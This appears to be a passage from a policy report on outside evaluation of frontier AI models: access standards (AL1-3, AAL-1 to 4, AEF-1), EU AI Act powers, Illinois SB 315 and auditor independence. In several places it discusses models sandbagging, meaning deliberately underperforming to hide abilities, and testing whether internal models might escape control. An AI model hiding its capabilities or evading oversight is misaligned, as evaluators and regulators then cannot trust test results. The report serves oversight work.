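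The other two organisations have closer ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research has worked with the company on testing methods meant to train scheming out of models, and will now assess whether training encourages such behaviour, so it may have to judge methods it helped to study. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders verifying OpenAI's claims should give it less weight than the other pilots.

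OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI vets Transluce's staff for conflicts and security risks. Vetting helps keep out spies, who could do a lot of damage, but it also gives the company some say over who examines it.

The evidence so far doesn't show that working closely with a company silences evaluators. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI while still negotiating its access, and METR questioned Anthropic's statements about research speed after eleven weeks as its guest. The right to discuss restrictions probably helped. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 made the conditions of the work confidential, so an evaluator in Apollo's position would have needed OpenAI's permission to complain about them. But these examples can't settle the question, because there would be no public record of an evaluator deciding to say nothing.

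### How much of this concerns capability?

Only METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were mainly about capability, and even that work was about how fast the models were improving. The four-company pilot also tested what internal models could do, but mainly to find out whether they might escape control. METR's two tests of monitoring systems and its investigation at OpenAI were about oversight and behaviour, and the four new pilots concern alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of training.

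Charnock and colleagues argue that developers increasingly use their strongest models for safety-critical work, and that outsiders can hardly assess the resulting risks without seeing internal systems. If only a few evaluators can work inside these companies, they may do more good by studying monitoring than by repeating a mathematics test.

Checking a claim that a model can't do something, or a claim about how it was trained or tested, often takes the same records that evaluators are now starting to see. METR's pilot will include samples of checkpoints and transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These could also show whether a published score came from an unusually lucky checkpoint, or whether the training exercises closely resembled a public benchmark. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but its assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour.

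Transluce may likewise see signs of sandbagging when it reads the raw reasoning of an internal-only model, but it couldn't publish that result. Neither its terms nor OpenAI's list for Apollo mentions fine-tuning, the method that did most to uncover hidden abilities in AISI's sandbagging game, though the "tools and compute" promised to Apollo might cover it. An agreement about a capability claim would need to settle whether evaluators may fine-tune the model before they arrived, along with their right to see every test run and to publish a result that contradicts the company's.

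## What do standards and laws require?

Evaluators who need a company's invitation have to negotiate terms for fine-tuning, test records and publication with each company. Several groups have proposed standards that would settle some of these terms in advance, and a few governments have started to write outside scrutiny into law. The European Union can now demand access to a model's weights. The American state laws mostly concern what a company publishes and whether it follows its own safety policy.

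### Three proposals for grading an evaluation

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level specifies what the outsider can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it and how long the work lasts.

In the same month, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues at 27 other institutions proposed a different scale. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that these audits examine both the model and the company, including how the company manages risks and protects its data.

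The third proposal, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for any outside evaluation and has no levels.

| Standard | Access to the model and information | Time | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with safety filters on or off; raw reasoning; system prompt; outline of the training data; statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
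| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the result |
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information | Weeks | Close to current outside testing |
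| AAL-2 | More internal information, including staff interviews | Months | Finding negligence, selective reporting and broken policies |
| AAL-3 | Nearly all internal information | Years | High assurance |
| AAL-4 | All internal information | Continuous, over years | Detecting deception by the developer |
| AEF-1 | Enough to assess the property being tested | Sufficient resources | Minimum conditions, including independence |

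Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "grey-box" access, but it includes fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues counted as white-box access. A developer that offers an evaluator "grey-box" access could therefore be offering only output probabilities, or permission to fine-tune as well.

The three access levels require nearly the same amount of time, but many evaluators have had less than the minimum. METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half of what AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an auditor who asks ten times will see three correct answers on average, but has a 3% chance of seeing none. An auditor who can read the output probabilities gets the 30% from a single query. This saves less time if the model reasons before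 it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to run.

The assurance levels require much more. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) compares AAL-1 to the tests that AI companies already commission and describes AAL-4 as "treaty grade", strong enough to support an international agreement. Brundage and his co-authors wanted leading developers to get AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and depth but covered only research acceleration.

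AEF-1 covers the evaluator's relationship with the developer as well as access. SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biology skills, helped write the standard and has published how it applies it. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs but never accepts funding that depends on the result. It chooses its methods, controls the written analysis and tells readers if it had too little access. A developer may have confidential information removed but can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.

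Readers often can't check whether an evaluation met such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects using public documents. The contracts were secret, so these documents gave only indirect evidence of access and independence, and a missing detail didn't prove that a safeguard was absent.

### One claim about biological weapons

A developer might claim that its new model can't give serious help to a biology graduate who wants to make a biological weapon. This could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its safeguards stop customers from getting at it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argues that evaluators need to test both the model's underlying ability and the model with its safeguards in place. SecureBio likewise asks for versions without safety filters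 or safety training.

If the model gives serious help at any level, the auditor has refuted the claim about ability and doesn't need to go deeper. The levels matter when the tests find nothing, and the table shows roughly what an auditor could say in that case.

| Level | The auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|
| AL1 | Four weeks of prompting a version without refusals produced no serious help. |
| AL2 | Training the model on our own examples didn't produce it either. |
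| AL3 | The activations, the make-up of the training data and the developer's test transcripts gave no sign of a hidden ability. |
| AAL-1 | Our tests support the claim if the developer's account of the model is true. |
| AAL-2 | Records and interviews suggest that the developer also reported its own tests fairly. |
| AAL-3 | Nearly all the company's records, examined over years, are consistent with the claim. |
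| AAL-4 | We would probably have noticed if the company had tried to deceive us. |

An auditor at AL1 can't rule out sandbagging, because a model without refusals can still deliberately underperform. AL2 allows fine-tuning, which is a stronger test, but the auditor needs training examples on the right subject. For biological weapons, the most informative examples might be too dangerous to write down, so an auditor would probably use harmless laboratory problems and accept a weaker result.

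The two scales measure different things, so an audit can score well on one and badly on the other. An auditor with AL3 access for five weeks could examine the model thoroughly and still not know whether the company keeps a stronger one for its staff. An auditor who spends a year reading documents and interviewing employees could find that out, but might never fine-tune a model.

AEF-1 requires auditors to disclose who paid, which versions of the model were available and which tests they ran. These disclosures give readers reasons to believe whatever the auditor concludes, but AEF-1 adds no conclusion of its own. SecureBio goes further and keeps some of its tasks entirely private so that it can check whether the others have leaked.

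### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the European Commission may request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model directly if that information isn't enough, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. The Article 92 power applies from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

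Article 92 mentions access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific and lets the Commission ask for the weights, the computers that run the model, permission to inspect and alter the system while using it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider can't impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

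The regulation doesn't mention training data or evaluation logs, but employee-level access would include many of them, and the Commission could request others under Article 91. It also doesn't mention helpful-only models, which are versions without safety measures, although Uuk had asked for an explicit right to them. The general wording probably covers these models because employees use them for testing.

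On paper, this is more access than any evaluator has had at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the request must fit the purpose of the evaluation, which must be to assess compliance or systemic risk. The Commission could use these powers to check the claim about biological weapons, but not to settle an argument about a mathematics score unrelated to either purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company could argue that its strongest internal model is one of these.

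The Act lets the Commission evaluate models but doesn't oblige it to test each one. Uuk criticised the draft regulation for not requiring the Commission to publish its findings and for setting no minimum length for an evaluation. The final article on access sets a deadline for granting access but no minimum duration for it.

### How much access is "adequate"?

The EU's Code of Practice covers routine testing. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way.

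The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains its requirements for outside testing. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about five times the higher estimate for Olmo 3, has systemic risk. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

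Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires that evaluation teams have "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, output probabilities, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Teams also get relevant training data, test sets and past results, and enough computing power and engineering help to find faults that lower the scores. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

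The phrase "where appropriate" can be read in very different ways. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's term "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, and they regard AL1 as the minimum. But Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of sandbagging, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. This favours AL2 for a model that may be able to help with a biological weapon. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already achieve AL2.

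Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own, with two exceptions. One applies when a company can't find qualified outside evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. Whether an outside check is required therefore depends partly on the company's own capability tests. If weak elicitation or sandbagging lowers the new model's scores, the company may conclude in good faith that no outside check is needed. The Code requires a safety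 margin for measurement errors, but a margin of a few points would not cover an ability as well hidden as those in AISI's sandbagging game.

### What American laws and promises cover

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits. Its SB 315 applies the requirement to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

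According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the company has met its obligations under the Act and has internal controls good enough to ensure that it does. Those obligations include writing a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, putting it into practice and publishing a summary of the assessments before release. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the law has rules on auditors' access, keeping records and publishing the results.

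An Illinois auditor may therefore need test logs to confirm that a company ran the biology tests its framework promised. The audit doesn't have to establish whether the model can help with a weapon. A company that promises to ask 200 questions and asks all 200 has kept its promise, even if it used a poor scaffold. METR went beyond checking compliance when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published the report and followed the stated procedure might have found nothing wrong.

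California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A published framework tells outsiders what a company has promised, but gives them no right to see the records they would need to check whether the company kept its promises.

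Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. OpenAI counts Apollo Research's pilot towards its commitments under the accord. The dispute over that pilot shows that companies can give outsiders very different terms and still keep a promise to bring them in.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Weights | Training records | Evaluation logs | What an outsider checks |
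|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, on request | Probably, on request | Probably, on request | Compliance, and capabilities that bear on systemic risk |
| Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Activations and gradients where appropriate; no right to a copy | Relevant training data | Past results; full logs not named | Capabilities and safeguards related to serious risks |
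| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Not needed for most compliance checks | As evidence of compliance | As evidence of compliance | The Act's duties and the company's internal controls |
| California and New York laws | Frontier developers | No audit | No audit | No audit | Only what the company publishes |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

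None of these rules requires outside verification of ordinary performance claims, such as a coding score or the number of attempts a model took to produce a proof. Customers who want those claims checked have to arrange it themselves or rely on groups such as Epoch AI.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Under the Code and the Illinois law, the developer chooses its own auditor. Auditors therefore have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be, because a strict auditor could lose the next contract. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest replacing evaluators from time to time so that they don't become too close to the company. However, each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

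Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, would help to start. No evaluator would then depend on a single client. But if the Forum also decided who received the money, the companies would still choose their evaluators as a group, so the fund would need independent managers.

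Buyers and insurers could choose the auditor instead. Kahn reports Brundage's view that insurers may require audits before they cover AI companies or businesses that rely on AI. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want an accurate report. It has less reason to care about an exaggerated test score that causes no insured loss, or about a catastrophe whose losses exceed the policy limit.

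When the EU evaluates a model, the Commission appoints the experts. It must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. The European Medicines Agency has stricter rules, which limit what experts can do if they worked for a drug company within the past three years. Uuk criticised the draft EU regulation for not requiring experts to declare their interests, and the final version requires this.

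Uuk also wants to exclude evaluators with current ties to any provider, including research funding and free computing. This would remove some subtle conflicts of interest, but it might exclude METR, which refuses payment but accepts free tokens. Evaluators would be more independent if they paid full price for millions of test queries, but many couldn't afford to.

### Accreditation and the shortage of auditors

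Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses the argument for making it a profession. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage suggests a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect financial auditors. An AI version could fine auditors who do poor work or withdraw their accreditation, and could attract experts by paying more than a government agency does.

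An accreditor needs a detailed standard to apply, and the field doesn't have one yet. Staff at Brundage's institute, AVERI, helped to write AEF-1, but he considers it an early "bronze standard". A "gold standard" would specify, for example, when auditors should see training records and whether they should do so on company laptops. Strict accreditation before such a standard exists could exclude capable newcomers and reward organisations for following procedures that nobody has shown to work.

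The Code is looser, accepting a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method that others use, or three years' work in the field as signs of technical or subject expertise. The evaluation team as a whole must have both kinds. Brundage similarly proposes mixed teams from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities, since few individuals have all the necessary skills.

A permanent team of six at each company, the size of Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, would require only 36 people for the six companies in the White House accord and up to 90 for the 15 that the Code's drafters had in mind. But these people would have to understand frontier models, and AI companies can offer them far higher salaries. The Code's drafters also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

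Hiring evaluators from AI companies would relieve the shortage but create more conflicts of interest. Uuk proposes letting evaluators come straight from these companies until August 2028, as long as they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. Evaluators would also have to wait 12 months before joining a company, so that they couldn't use a favorable report to get a job.

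### Secrecy and delay

Developers have reasonable objections to compulsory access. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and suited to their purpose. The Code requires outside evaluators to have security procedures and protect confidential information, and the Commission's experts must do the same. How well these rules protect developers depends on the evaluator's actual security, and a government that holds the weights of several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

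Keeping an evaluator's tests secret can also conflict with security. Developers log what users do partly to detect theft or misuse, but the same logs would reveal the evaluator's test questions. The EU regulation lets the Commission have this logging switched off to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Code similarly bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission. Both rules protect the tests but make it harder to catch a careless or dishonest evaluator.

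Delays set developers back when models improve quickly. Twenty working days is four weeks, longer than the extra training that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 Think. A developer can either lose that time by freezing the model for testing or keep training and risk releasing a version the evaluators never tested. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Evaluators could run most of their tests on an earlier checkpoint and briefly retest the final one, although a short retest could miss an ability that appeared in between.

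### When a weak audit is worse than none

Brundage worries that auditors will produce large numbers of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Enron committed accounting fraud even though it had an auditor. A bad audit can do more harm than no audit if customers or regulators relax their own checks because of it.

The Illinois law carries some of this risk because its reports will cover compliance, while many readers will want to know whether a model is safe. A headline that a company "passed its AI safety audit" could be accurate even if nobody outside the company had tested the model for dangerous biology skills. The law requires auditors to be competent and free of certain conflicts of interest, which should prevent the worst audits but doesn't widen what auditors examine.

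A limited evaluation does less harm when the evaluators state its limits. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk notes, so readers of the report knew not to treat a low score as proof that the model lacked a capability. If auditors had to state their access and assurance level on the first page of every report, a company would find it harder to advertise an AAL-1 result as a higher level of assurance.
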